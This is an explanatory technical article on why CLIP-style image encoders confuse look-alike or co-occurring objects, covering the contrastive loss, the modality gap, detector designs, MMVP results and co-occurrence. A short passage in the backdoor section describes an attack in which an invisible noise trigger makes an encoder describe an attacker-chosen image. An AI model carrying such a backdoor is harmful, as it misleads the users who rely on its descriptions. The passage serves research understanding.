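# Confusion between similar objects in CLIP vision encoders and the false detections it causes

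## How CLIP represents an image and how a detector reads it

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns an image into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same with text. OpenAI trained the two together so that a photograph and its caption get similar embeddings. Other laboratories have since built similar image encoders, such as Google's SigLIP, and the whole family is called CLIP-style encoders. An image embedding takes little compute to produce and holds much information about what is in the picture, so engineers often leave the encoder unchanged and add a small detector that takes the embedding as input.

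Detectors of this sort can mistake one object for another. For example, a detector meant to find red balloons in street photographs might fire at a red traffic light, which is also round, red and up in the air. A detector meant to find traffic cones might fire at a roadblock with no cone anywhere near it. The roadblock doesn't look much like a cone, but the two appear in the same photographs and captions. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of either pair, so they serve here as illustrations, and the evidence has to come from studies of other objects. How either mistake could happen depends on what the embedding contains and how the detector uses it.

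### From pixels to one vector

Most CLIP-style image encoders are Vision Transformers, networks that treat an image as a sequence of small square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, gives 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 in all. The network turns each patch into a vector and passes the sequence through a stack of layers, where each vector takes in information from the others. The original CLIP adds a vector called the class token, which doesn't represent any one patch but collects information from all of them. After the last layer, CLIP keeps only the class token.

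*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (OpenAI, 2021) describes two more steps. First, a learned matrix (a linear projection) maps the class token to a vector with as many numbers as the text vectors, for example 512 or 768. Then CLIP divides this vector by its length, so that every embedding has length 1 and only its direction matters. CLIP therefore represents a whole street scene, including its cars, sky and traffic lights, as a single direction. The dot product of two such vectors is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

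### The contrastive loss

Training runs on batches of image-caption pairs. A batch of N pairs gives N² combinations of an image with a caption, and N of these are right. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, write the objective as the average of two losses. If $x_i$ is the image vector of pair $i$, $y_i$ its caption vector and $\tau$ a number called the temperature, the image-to-text loss is

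$$\mathcal{L}_{I\to T} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

The fraction turns the similarities between image $i$ and all N captions into shares that add up to 1, and the loss is low when the right caption has nearly the whole share. The text-to-image loss does the same from the caption's side:

$$\mathcal{L}_{T\to I} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_j\cdot y_i/\tau)}$$

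Training adjusts both encoders to lower the average of the two losses, $\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathcal{L}_{I\to T}+\mathcal{L}_{T\to I})$. The temperature is also learned. In the finished CLIP it is 1/100, so the formula multiplies every cosine by 100 before the exponential, and small differences become large ones.

Take a batch of three pairs. The cosines in this table are invented, though their size is realistic.

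| Photograph | "a red balloon" | "a red traffic light" | "a traffic cone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red balloon | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Red traffic light | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Traffic cone | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

For the balloon photograph, the scaled values are 28, 26 and 20. The right caption outweighs the traffic light caption by a factor of e², about 7.4, and the cone caption by e⁸, about 3,000. The right caption's share is therefore 0.88, which gives a loss of −ln 0.88, about 0.13. For the traffic light photograph, the right caption leads its nearest rival by 0.05 before scaling, which gives a share of 0.99 and a loss of 0.009. For the cone photograph, the loss is 0.0003. The loss averages 0.046 over the three rows and 0.023 over the three columns (the captions' side), and the total loss, the mean of the two, is 0.034.

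Most of that total comes from the 0.26 between the balloon photograph and the traffic light caption, so the next training step will mainly lower this number and raise the 0.28 and 0.29. The effect weakens quickly as the gap grows. Once the correct caption scores 0.05 higher than a wrong one, that wrong caption adds almost nothing to the loss. In a batch of thousands, however, these small contributions add up, so the correct caption needs a larger lead over most of the wrong ones. The effect also requires both objects to be in the same batch. If the traffic light pair were replaced with a picture of a cake and its caption, the balloon photograph's loss would drop to almost nothing, however close balloons and traffic lights may be.

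SigLIP keeps the two encoders but replaces the softmax (the step that produces shares) with a sigmoid loss. Each cell of the table then becomes a separate yes-or-no decision about whether the image and caption match, so the captions no longer divide a fixed total. Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *DiffCLIP*, credit the sigmoid loss with allowing larger training batches and improving robustness to noisy labels.

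### Two similarities on two scales

Every product in these formulas pairs an image with a caption, so none compares two images. People still routinely compare images by their CLIP vectors, and a detector that looks for the nearest stored photograph depends entirely on that comparison.

*Cross the Gap* (2025) considers an image and two captions that express the same thing. The loss can hold both captions at the same distance from the image while they lie anywhere on a sphere around it, close together or far apart. The argument also applies to one caption and two images. If both images have cosine $a$ with the caption, their cosine with each other can be anything from $2a^2-1$ to 1. For $a = 0.25$ that range is −0.875 to 1, so we can infer almost nothing about how close the two images are from their scores on one caption. *Cross the Gap* calls this problem intra-modal misalignment and argues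 that the loss does not constrain similarity within one modality at all. That seems a little too strong for a real batch, because two images with the same scores on thousands of varied captions can't be far apart in the directions that those captions cover. Still, the constraint is indirect, and a balloon photograph can end up closer to a traffic light photograph than the captions alone would justify.

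The two similarities also have very different typical sizes. Marwood, Baluja and Alon (2023), in *Diversity and Diffusion*, measured both on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The mean cosine was 0.84 between photographs and class centroids (each the average vector of a class's training photographs, rescaled to length one) and 0.24 between photographs and text prompts for the classes. Despite the much lower cosine, the prompts classified 70.1% of the photographs correctly, compared with 75.1% for the centroids.

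This is due to the modality gap, which means that image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the sphere. Liang and colleagues found a distance of 0.82 between the centre of the image vectors and the centre of the text vectors, on 5,000 pairs from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. Marwood and colleagues could separate the two sets completely with a flat plane. Vectors within each region are close together. Liang and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.47 for CLIP's Vision Transformer over all pairs of COCO images, even though most of the pairs are unrelated.

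Image-text and image-image comparisons therefore need different thresholds. With a threshold of 0.8, a detector that compares photographs with the text "a photo of a red balloon" would practically never fire. With a threshold of 0.25, a detector that compares photographs with stored balloon photographs would fire at most pictures, since even unrelated photographs have an average similarity of 0.47. These figures don't carry over from one encoder or dataset to another. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports an average similarity of about 0.3 within a modality and about zero across modalities, also on COCO. In the same paper, subtracting the mean image vector from all images and the mean text vector from all texts, then rescaling, brings all the averages to zero. This removes the offset but doesn't show that the same threshold would then suit both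 comparisons, so a careful builder would still set each one separately.

The cause of the gap is less settled. Liang and colleagues argue that it arises at the start of training. A network with random weights already squeezes its outputs into a narrow cone (two inputs to an untrained ResNet, an older type of image network, have an average cosine of 0.99), two networks produce two different cones, and the contrastive loss then preserves the separation. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) argues that this explanation is incomplete. It simulates an ideal case without separate starting cones or mismatched pairs, finds that the gap is still there when training ends, and attributes it to contrastive training itself. Scale reduces the gap without obviously removing it. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), the gap shrinks roughly steadily as either encoder grows, apart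 from a small rise for the two largest image encoders. *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) describes the gap as a problem in both CLIP and SigLIP and measures it with the same distance between centres.

### Three detectors on the same vector

The simplest detector needs no example images. Someone writes "a photo of a red balloon", the text encoder turns it into a vector $t$, and the detector fires when the prompt score $x\cdot t$ exceeds a threshold. OpenAI instead tested CLIP by giving each class a prompt of the form "A photo of a {label}" and choosing the class with the highest score. With that method, the prompt for a traffic light would have a good chance of outscoring the balloon prompt on a picture of a traffic light. A detector with only the balloon prompt makes no such comparison, so it fires on the traffic light whenever the balloon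 score exceeds the threshold. The prompt vector can also be in the wrong place. Marwood and colleagues found that the "hammer" prompt was the nearest one for only 14% of ImageNet's hammer photographs.

A nearest-example detector stores the vectors of some photographs that contain the target and fires when a new image's vector is close enough to one of them, or to their centroid. Comparing images with images avoids the modality gap, but it relies on image-to-image similarity, which the loss constrains only loosely. The vectors also represent whole pictures. If a stored photograph shows a balloon above a street, its vector encodes the street too, and a photograph of another street can match it. Averaging the stored vectors slightly reduces the effect of unusual examples. Across all the combinations of sources that Marwood and colleagues tried, the single nearest example gave 74.6% accuracy,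 the centroid 77.1% and a vote among the five nearest 77.3%. These accuracies are for choosing among 1,000 classes, though, and a detector mostly receives pictures that belong to none of its classes.

The linear probe needs labelled images both with and without the target. Training finds a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$, and the detector fires when $w\cdot x + b$ is above zero. The prompt score has the same form, with the caption's embedding $t$ in place of $w$, and OpenAI's paper describes the prompt method as a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. The centroid detector also has this form, with the average of the positive examples as its weights. Only the probe uses negative examples, so only the probe can put its weight on whatever distinguishes a balloon from a traffic light and ignore what they share.

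Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.95 are √(2 × 0.05), or about 0.32, apart. A nearest-example detector that stores one of them and has a cosine threshold of 0.9 fires on both. A probe whose weights point along the difference can separate them if the difference is consistent from picture to picture and the negatives include red traffic lights. Whether CLIP's vectors contain such a difference has to be measured.

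### What a multimodal language model receives

Most models that answer questions about pictures use the patch vectors, which CLIP's own scoring discards, instead of the single vector. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. The model cuts a large image into up to 12 tiles of 384 by 384 pixels and adds a thumbnail of the whole image. SigLIP 2 encodes each tile as 729 patch vectors of 1,152 numbers. A rearrangement step merges these three at a time into 243 longer vectors, and a small two-layer network converts them to the language model's input format. The language model then processes them together with the question.

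A typical CLIP embedding has 512 numbers, while a multimodal model may receive more than 40,000. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) makes this comparison and suggests that the projection into the shared space with text drops detail. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about pooling, with indirect evidence from an attempt to predict how well a multimodal model would perform before training it. The�score used for prediction measures how often images that are close neighbours for the vision encoder have captions that are close neighbours for the language model. Its rank correlation with performance was 0.19 with one vector per image and 0.55 with a patch-by-patch comparison. Rescaling the vectors so that a few directions no longer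 dominate gave 0.78, so detail lost in pooling is only part of the problem. A confusion measured on the single embedding may therefore be weaker or absent in a multimodal model built on the same encoder, and needs to be tested there.

### Backdoors and error rates

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. In Liu and Zhang's attack, the trigger is a noise pattern too faint for people to see. The encoder gives an image with this pattern nearly the same representation as a different image chosen by the attacker, so the language model that receives it describes the wrong image. A trigger can also be an ordinary object, such as a red balloon in a photograph. If a model with that trigger also shows the planted behaviour when given a photograph of a red traffic light, that is a false activation. A CLIP-based detector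 set up to find the balloon can also mistake the traffic light for it.

Two numbers describe how often a detector reports a target that isn't there. The false positive rate is the share of images without the target on which it fires, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. Suppose a detector fires on 5 of 200 street photographs without a balloon and on 15 photographs with one. Its false positive rate is 5 in 200, or 2.5%. Its precision is 15 in 20, or 75%, and would be much lower if balloons were rarer.

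### Which current systems use such encoders

CLIP is five years old, but its design is still widely used. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, November 2026), a study from Meta and New York University, reports that most multimodal models still rely on a separately pretrained vision encoder, and that a common choice is SigLIP 2, which was trained on 40 billion image-text samples. *Firebolt-VL* (2026) builds on SigLIP.

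Some prominent models are exceptions. The Kimi team trained Kimi K3's encoder from scratch together with the language model. Gemma 4 has no separate encoder and feeds patches of pixels into the language model more or less directly. Thinking Machines Lab also released Inkling without an encoder, but its successor, Inkling 2 Small, has one with 292 million parameters. LLaVA, an early and widely copied open model, kept its CLIP encoder frozen, but many later teams that start from a CLIP-style encoder update it during multimodal training, so measurements on the original weights apply only loosely to those models. All of these models have published architectures.

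These results therefore apply most directly to detectors built on frozen embeddings, less directly to multimodal models with a frozen CLIP-style encoder, and hardly at all to Kimi K3 or Gemma 4. More models may join that last group, because Brown and colleagues found that encoders trained from scratch alongside the language model did just as well on questions about images as encoders pretrained on the same data, at equal total compute. When they started from an already trained language model, the CLIP-style encoder did worse, mostly on text in images, charts and questions that depend on visual detail. They suspect that contrastive features miss fine detail which the language model then has to recover, but they did not test this separately.

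## Objects that look alike: red traffic lights and red balloons

A red traffic light and a red balloon can share colour, shape, size and position in an image. If a photograph covers 20 metres of street and the encoder receives it at 224 pixels across, a 30-centimetre balloon is about three pixels wide, and so is the lit lamp of a traffic light. The balloon's string is no longer visible, and the black housing around the lamp is a strip of roughly 4 by 11 pixels. Some of the confusion can therefore come from shrinking the picture before the encoder processes it. In a closer shot, the pixels show the difference clearly, and the risk of confusion depends on how much that difference affects the embedding.

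### A worked example with four parts

In this example, which uses invented numbers, each photograph's embedding has four independent parts: the scene (with a strength of 0.70), the colour red (0.40), roundness (0.30) and the identity of the object (0.51). The squares of the strengths add up to 1, apart from rounding, so the embedding has length 1. The cosine similarity of two photographs is the sum of the squared strengths of the parts they share. The detector has stored one photograph, of a red balloon in a street.

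| New photograph | Parts shared with the stored one | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Red traffic light, same street | scene, red, round | 0.49 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.74 |
| Red balloon, park | red, round, identity | 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.26 = 0.51 |
| Square blue sign, same street | scene | 0.49 |
| Red traffic light, another place | red, round | 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 |

A nearest-example detector scores the traffic light higher than the real balloon, so any threshold low enough to detect the balloon in the park also falsely detects the traffic light.

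Being red and round adds the same 0.25 to the scores of the traffic light and the balloon, so which one scores higher depends only on whether the scene adds more than the object's identity. The resemblance matters because it raises the traffic light's score above that of everything else in the street. With a threshold of 0.6, the detector ignores the blue sign but falsely detects the traffic light and misses the balloon in the park. The same traffic light in another place scores only 0.25, so in this example resemblance alone isn't enough to cause a false detection.

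The example assumes that the four parts are at right angles to each other and that each part has the same strength in every photograph. It also assumes that a balloon and a traffic light have nothing in common as objects, nor a street and a park as scenes. Real embeddings are less tidy, and even unrelated photographs have a cosine well above zero. The example also makes the scene part large. This fits a remark in *VisualScratchpad* (2026) that CLIP's later layers mostly reflect whole scenes, but a close-up of a balloon would have a weaker scene part and a stronger identity part. Swapping those two strengths gives the traffic light 0.51 and the park balloon 0.74.

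If the detector averages stored balloon photographs from many unrelated scenes, the scene parts nearly disappear from the average. After rescaling, a balloon in a new place scores about 0.71 and a traffic light about 0.35.

### Why training leaves them close

CLIP's loss separates two photographs only as far as needed to match them to their captions in their batches. Suppose the balloon photograph is captioned "Saturday market in Bristol" and the traffic light photograph "Evening traffic in Bristol". The encoder can match the first to its caption by the stalls and the second by the cars, without representing the balloon or the light.

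Even when the captions name the objects, training compares a balloon photograph with a traffic light caption only if both are in the same batch. *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts CLIP's training at 32 passes over 400 million pairs. Suppose that one caption in a million mentions a red traffic light. With batches of 32,768 pairs, about one batch in 30 then contains such a caption, and a given balloon photograph is compared with one about once in the whole of training. The real rate may be higher, and the encoder also learns from other balloon photographs, but direct comparisons between two particular objects are probably scarce. *SuperCLIP* (2025) similarly argues that the combinations an encoder would need to learn fine distinctions are rare and inconsistent in the captions.

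Most of the wrong captions are easy to reject because, according to *FineGen* (2026), they are often so different in meaning from the image that the overall context rules them out, which leaves little pressure to learn local attributes. *Which Negatives Matter?* (2026) fine-tunes Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP for longer captions, in batches of 128. Because the wrong captions are so easy to reject, the loss falls below 0.00001 within the first tens of steps, long before the model separates the similar pairs. A pretrained model with small batches will reach that point faster than the original CLIP did, but the same mechanism should apply to both.

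Increasing the batch size may not be a simple fix, even though it makes a balloon and a traffic light more likely to appear in the same batch. *β-CLIP* (2025) reports that larger batches lowered performance on fine-grained retrieval, by up to 3.4 points on the hard part of the test. Its method matches captions to parts of images as well as to whole images, and the paper attributes the drop to the extra wrong captions, which strengthened the whole-image objective at the expense of the detailed one. Ordinary CLIP training has no such detailed objective, so the result may not apply to it.

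The general name for this problem is feature suppression. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) formally defines an encoder as suppressing a feature if the distribution of its vectors is the same whatever value that feature takes. *Reducing Predictive Feature Suppression in Resource-Constrained Contrastive Image-Caption Retrieval* (2022) recounts an early experiment with images that combined a handwritten digit with an object. The encoder favoured the digit, which was easier to learn. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) studies audio embeddings and looks for the cause in the training data, whereas earlier work mostly blamed the loss or the choice of negative examples. CLIP classifies objects well, so it can't have suppressed object identity altogether. Partial suppression is more plausible for a small balloon in a busy street, where the vector may encode the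 balloon's identity only weakly.

### CLIP-blind pairs

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for "CLIP-blind pairs", which are pairs of visibly different images to which CLIP gives nearly the same embedding. They used DINOv2, an encoder that Meta trained on images without captions, as an automatic measure of whether two images look different. A pair qualified if the cosine similarity of its embeddings was above 0.95 in CLIP ViT-L/14 and below 0.6 in DINOv2 ViT-L/14. The images came from ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of web pictures selected for visual appeal.

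They then chose 150 pairs and wrote a question about the detail CLIP had missed in each, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. The resulting test, MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns), has 300 questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so guessing yields 25%. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model of late 2023, scored 38.7%, and LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. GPT-4V scored 40.3% when the order of the answer options was swapped, so the order doesn't explain its low score. These models are three years old, and their scores don't describe current models.

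Tong and colleagues also had GPT-4 sort the questions into nine visual patterns, and built a second test, MMVP-VLM, for the encoders themselves. Each pattern has 15 pairs of images with captions, and the encoder must match both images of a pair to the right captions. This table gives the percentage of pairs matched correctly for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at two image sizes and for a SigLIP model.

| Pattern | What differs | CLIP, 224 pixels | CLIP, 336 pixels | SigLIP, 224 pixels |
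|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | Which way something faces or moves | 13.3 | 0.0 | 26.7 |
| Presence of specific features | Whether some element is there | 13.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| State and condition | For example, whether the ground is wet | 20.0 | 40.0 | 53.3 |
| Quantity and count | The number of objects or features | 20.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| Position and relation | Where things are relative to each other | 13.3 | 6.7 | 20.0 |
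| Colour and appearance | The colour of an object or element | 53.3 | 20.0 | 66.7 |
| Structure and physical characteristics | Physical attributes of an object | 20.0 | 33.3 | 40.0 |
| Text | Words or symbols in the image | 6.7 | 6.7 | 20.0 |
| Viewpoint and perspective | Where the camera is | 13.3 | 33.3 | 53.3 |
| Average | | 19.3 | 20.0 | 37.8 |

Each pattern has only 15 pairs, so a model's score on any one pattern is noisy. CLIP's colour score falls from eight pairs to three when the image gets larger, but that is weak evidence of a real effect. The averages cover 135 pairs and are steadier. The best average among the ten models was 39.3%. Tong and colleagues conclude that larger models and more data help only with colour and state, though *un²CLIP* (2025) reports that fine-tuning can raise the scores.

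A red traffic light and a red balloon have the same colour but differ in structure and in details such as the housing or the string. The rows for structure and specific features are therefore closer to this case, and CLIP does poorly on both. Colour is one of the easier patterns for most of these encoders, but that row is less relevant because its pairs differ in colour. However, many MMVP questions concern one kind of object in two states, such as a dog facing left or right, which captions rarely mention. CLIP had more chance to learn the difference between balloons and traffic lights because captions do mention them, so the MMVP scores may overstate the problem for two different objects.

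The weaknesses seem to carry over to multimodal models with a CLIP encoder. Across the nine patterns, the scores of two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, had correlations of 0.87 and 0.71 with CLIP's. The correlation was 0.31 for GPT-4V, whose encoder OpenAI hasn't described. Nine points are very few for a correlation, and a pattern can also be hard for every model, whatever encoder it uses.

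### DINOv2 is only one yardstick

A low cosine in DINOv2 may not mean that two images really look different. This hardly matters for the 150 pairs in MMVP, because people could see the differences and answer questions about them. But DINOv2 determined which candidate pairs they looked at. If DINOv2 also gives a traffic light and a balloon similar vectors because both are red and round, their cosine will be above 0.6 and the pair will fail the criterion, however close the two are in CLIP. A search of this kind is therefore poorly suited to finding confusions that colour and shape cause.

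Liu and colleagues give some reason to expect this. They trained a CLIP and a DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2) on the same 10 million images, with the same architecture and number of passes, so the captions were the main difference. They then looked for pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in one model and below 0.5 in the other. They found such pairs in both directions, so by CLIP's standard there are DINO-blind pairs too. In their examples, CLIP grouped images by type of object or by written text, and DINO grouped them by colour and style.

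The captions also helped CLIP tell similar objects apart. A linear probe on its embeddings identified car models with 74.7% accuracy, compared with 54.1% for DINO, and bird species with 52.3%, compared with 43.0%. DINO did slightly better on flowers, with 80.7% to CLIP's 78.7%. So training with captions that name traffic lights and balloons probably makes the two easier to distinguish than training on images alone.

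Liu and colleagues also compared average cosine similarities. The average was 0.713 in CLIP and 0.877 in DINO for images of different letters and digits, and 0.497 in CLIP and 0.478 in DINO for simple patterns such as grids and dots. They take the second comparison as support for DINO's greater sensitivity to visual structure, but this evidence is thin because the gap is 0.019 and the two encoders may have different average similarities for images in general.

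The selection of the pairs is a bigger problem than the yardstick. *un²CLIP* describes them as collected adversarially to the original CLIP, so CLIP's score on them is low partly by design and isn't an error rate for ordinary pictures. ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs form about 820 billion pairs, and if only one in a billion met the criteria, a full search would still find around 800. The 150 blind pairs show that CLIP can fail in this way, but not how often it does. SigLIP's 37.8% is a little more informative because nobody selected the pairs against SigLIP, but it still comes from images that were hard for CLIP, a closely related model.

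The same selection favours DINOv2, because every pair in MMVP is one that DINOv2 separates. Some gain was therefore to be expected when Tong and colleagues mixed DINOv2 features into LLaVA. The MMVP score rose from 5.5% with CLIP features alone to 18.7% with three quarters DINOv2 features, while a measure of how well the model followed instructions fell from 81.8 to 75.8. This gain doesn't show that DINOv2 would do better on pairs that share colour and shape.

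### Measurements of colour and shape

Other studies vary colour and shape directly, which avoids the need for a second encoder. None of them includes traffic lights or balloons.

Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, made 440,000 images of a single coloured shape on a plain background and had CLIP choose a colour to complete the prompt "The color of the object is ...". CLIP chose correctly 93% of the time when a coloured shape was on a white, grey or black background, and 83% when the background was another colour. When a white, grey or black shape was on a coloured background, CLIP nearly always chose the background's colour and was right in fewer than 1% of cases. A red object in a grey street is therefore close to the ideal case for CLIP to identify colour, while the black housing that would identify a traffic light is the kind of feature CLIP tends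 to miss when a stronger colour is present. These two inferences extrapolate from plain shapes and text prompts, and nobody has checked them on photographs of streets.

Written words can override colour. Arias and colleagues also tested CLIP on colour names written in ink of a different colour, on a white background. CLIP labelled 81% of the images with the written colour and 17% with the ink colour. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) found the same tendency in a smaller set, where 87 of 90 image embeddings were nearer to the written word. A balloon with printing on it may therefore have a rather different embedding from a plain one.

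In natural photographs, CLIP-style encoders seem to capture the colour of the main object better than that of the background. In *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) trained linear probes on eleven encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP 2, to read the colour of the foreground object and of the background. For the encoders trained with text, accuracy was 12 to 14 percentage points higher for the object than for the background. For masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in missing parts of images, the gap was between 0 and 2 points. So CLIP-style embeddings hold the colour of a large balloon in the foreground fairly well, but they may hold the colour of a small balloon above a street less well because it is part of the background.

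The most direct evidence on shape comes from *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (Prakash, Oozeer et al., 2026). Each test image contains three simple shapes, drawn from six shapes and seven colours, which gives 13,244 combinations. Given a caption such as "blue circle, green star, red pentagon", the encoder ranked the right image first only 3.5% of the time. With colour held fixed, the most common error was swapping a pentagon and a hexagon, and the encoder also often mixed up stars and triangles. When each image held a single shape, a procedure that matched all the images and captions jointly paired them perfectly. The trouble arose when one vector had to represent several objects, as it does for a street photograph.

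The errors that Prakash and colleagues report come from comparing text with images, so they don't show that two image embeddings are nearly the same. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) gives a reason not to assume they are, since linear classifiers on image embeddings could detect a red sphere hidden among red cubes and green spheres.

Evidence from ordinary photographs is mostly anecdotal. In *Unveiling Glitches*, Ranjan, Wen and Bhat (2024) shifted, rotated, resized and sheared a picture of orange portable toilets. CLIP had ranked the right caption high for the original picture, but for the altered one it preferred a caption about a man with a big orange backpack. The shared colour seems to have led to the confusion.

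Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference*, come closest to testing a detector on look-alikes. They collected about 500 images of real things in 16 categories, such as dogs, spiders and cars, and about 700 images of toys, statues, drawings and chance patterns that resemble them. A detector with the single prompt "A photo of a ..." and the best of several thresholds told the real things from the look-alikes with 69% accuracy. Rejecting every image would have scored about 58%, the share of images that were look-alikes. Using two competing prompts, one for the real object and one for something that looks like it, raised the accuracy to 81%. Classifying images by the difference between the average look-alike and the average real image, computed from the other 15 categories, reached 88% without any prompt. Traffic lights may well be easier to reject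 than these look-alikes, since they aren't meant to resemble balloons the way a toy dog is meant to resemble a dog, but the lack of a competing prompt would still be a weakness.

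## Objects that appear together: roadblocks and traffic cones

A concrete barrier across a road has a very different shape from a traffic cone, so if a cone detector fires at a roadblock, the reason is probably how people use and describe the two objects. Cones and barriers have related meanings because both close a road or part of one. They also tend to appear together, mostly at road works, so one photograph or caption often contains both. This co-occurrence can lead to concept hallucination, a high score for an absent object that the rest of the picture suggests.

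### Two test photographs

Two photographs could help to separate the explanations. The first shows a single cone in an empty car park, with nothing else related to road works. If a roadblock detector fires, the surroundings can't be the reason, so related meaning becomes a more likely explanation. The second shows road works with an excavator and fresh asphalt but no cone or barrier. An excavator doesn't do the job of a cone, so if a cone detector fires here, co-occurrence is the likely reason. Because every picture gets some score, the first photograph needs to be compared with one of the same car park without the cone, and the second with one of an ordinary stretch of the same road.

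The car park result would still be ambiguous, because the encoder was trained on many pictures of cones with captions about road works. A lone cone may therefore get an embedding close to road works in general, including barriers, even though the test picture shows no road works. A photograph of a bollard in a pedestrian street would help, since a bollard closes a road to cars but seldom stands at road works. If the bollard raises the roadblock score as much as the cone does, shared meaning is the better explanation. If only the cone raises it, the encoder has probably learned the association from pictures and captions that contain both cones and roadblocks.

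### What the training loss rewards

The captions determine how close the two objects should be. To derive this, let $p(I,T)$ be the probability of drawing image $I$ together with caption $T$ from the training data, and let $p(I)$ and $p(T)$ be the probabilities of drawing each by itself. A batch contains image $I$ and captions $T_1,\dots,T_N$, of which one belongs to the image and the others are random draws. If caption $j$ is the right one, this set of captions has the probability

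$$p(T_j\mid I)\prod_{k\neq j}p(T_k)=\frac{p(T_j\mid I)}{p(T_j)}\prod_{k=1}^{N}p(T_k)$$

The product on the right-hand side is the same whichever caption is right, so it cancels when we compare the captions. The probability that caption $j$ is right is therefore

$$P(j)=\frac{r(I,T_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}r(I,T_k)},\qquad r(I,T)=\frac{p(T\mid I)}{p(T)}=\frac{p(I,T)}{p(I)\,p(T)}$$

The share in CLIP's image-to-text loss has the same form, with $\exp(s(I,T))$ in place of $r(I,T)$, where $s$ is the cosine divided by the temperature. The average loss is lowest when the shares equal the true probabilities. This determines $\exp(s)$ up to a factor that can differ between images, because such a factor cancels in the fraction. The text-to-image loss determines it up to a factor that can differ between captions. Both conditions hold together only if the factor is the same for all images and captions, so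 the best possible score is

$$s^*(I,T)=\log\frac{p(I,T)}{p(I)\,p(T)}+c$$

*Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) gives the same optimum. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the image and the caption, which is positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance and negative if less often. SigLIP's sigmoid loss gives the same ratio with a different constant.

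The ratio compares how often a caption occurs with this image to how often it occurs with images in general. It doesn't measure whether the object is in the image. If two images have the same distribution of captions, they get the same score with every caption, even if they look different. If the caption embeddings also span the embedding space, the two image embeddings must be identical.

### A worked example with four captions

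Suppose that photographs of cones, barriers and balloons are equally common and that there are only four possible captions. All the percentages are invented.

| Caption | Cone photographs | Barrier photographs | Balloon photographs | All photographs | Ratio for cones | Ratio for barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "road works" | 60% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| "traffic cone" | 30% | 5% | 0% | 11.7% | 2.57 | 0.43 |
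| "barrier" | 10% | 35% | 0% | 15% | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| "birthday party" | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% | 0 | 0 |

The caption "road works" goes with 60% of the cone photographs and 40% of all photographs, so its ratio for cones is 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. The ratio for barriers is the same, so this caption doesn't help distinguish the two objects. The caption "traffic cone" does, because its ratio is six times as high for cones as for barriers.

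If the caption "traffic cone" is six times as common for cone photographs as for barrier photographs, even an ideal encoder's scaled scores for the two would differ by only ln 6, or about 1.79. At CLIP's temperature of 1/100, this is a cosine difference of 0.018, and the threshold would have to fall within that range. If only 0.3% of barrier photographs had the caption, the difference would be 0.046.

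Balloons never share a caption with cones here, so the ideal score between a balloon photograph and "traffic cone" is minus infinity. A cosine can't go below −1, but training would push the score far down. It would do the same for a red balloon and a red traffic light if their captions never overlapped, however similar they looked. Confusion between look-alikes with different captions therefore suggests that the encoder has not reached the optimum, whereas cones and barriers stay close even at the optimum.

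Kinship and co-occurrence affect the captions differently. If people write "road closed" under both a lone cone and a lone barrier, the two objects share captions because of their meaning, and an ideal encoder will keep them close. Co-occurrence on its own has less effect at the optimum, because $p(T\mid I)$ depends on the whole picture. Some of the 5% of barrier photographs captioned "traffic cone" probably show a cone next to the barrier. An ideal encoder would give these a high cone score and the other barrier photographs a low one. If the cone prompt scores high on pictures of road works without cones, either the captions mention cones that aren't visible or the encoder falls short of the optimum.

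### Finite data and short vectors

Most pictures in CLIP's training data presumably have only one caption, so the encoder has to infer from similar pictures which other captions would fit. If most photographs of road works show cones, the score for road works without cones will depend heavily on pictures that do contain them. This is probably how co-occurrence leads to most false detections.

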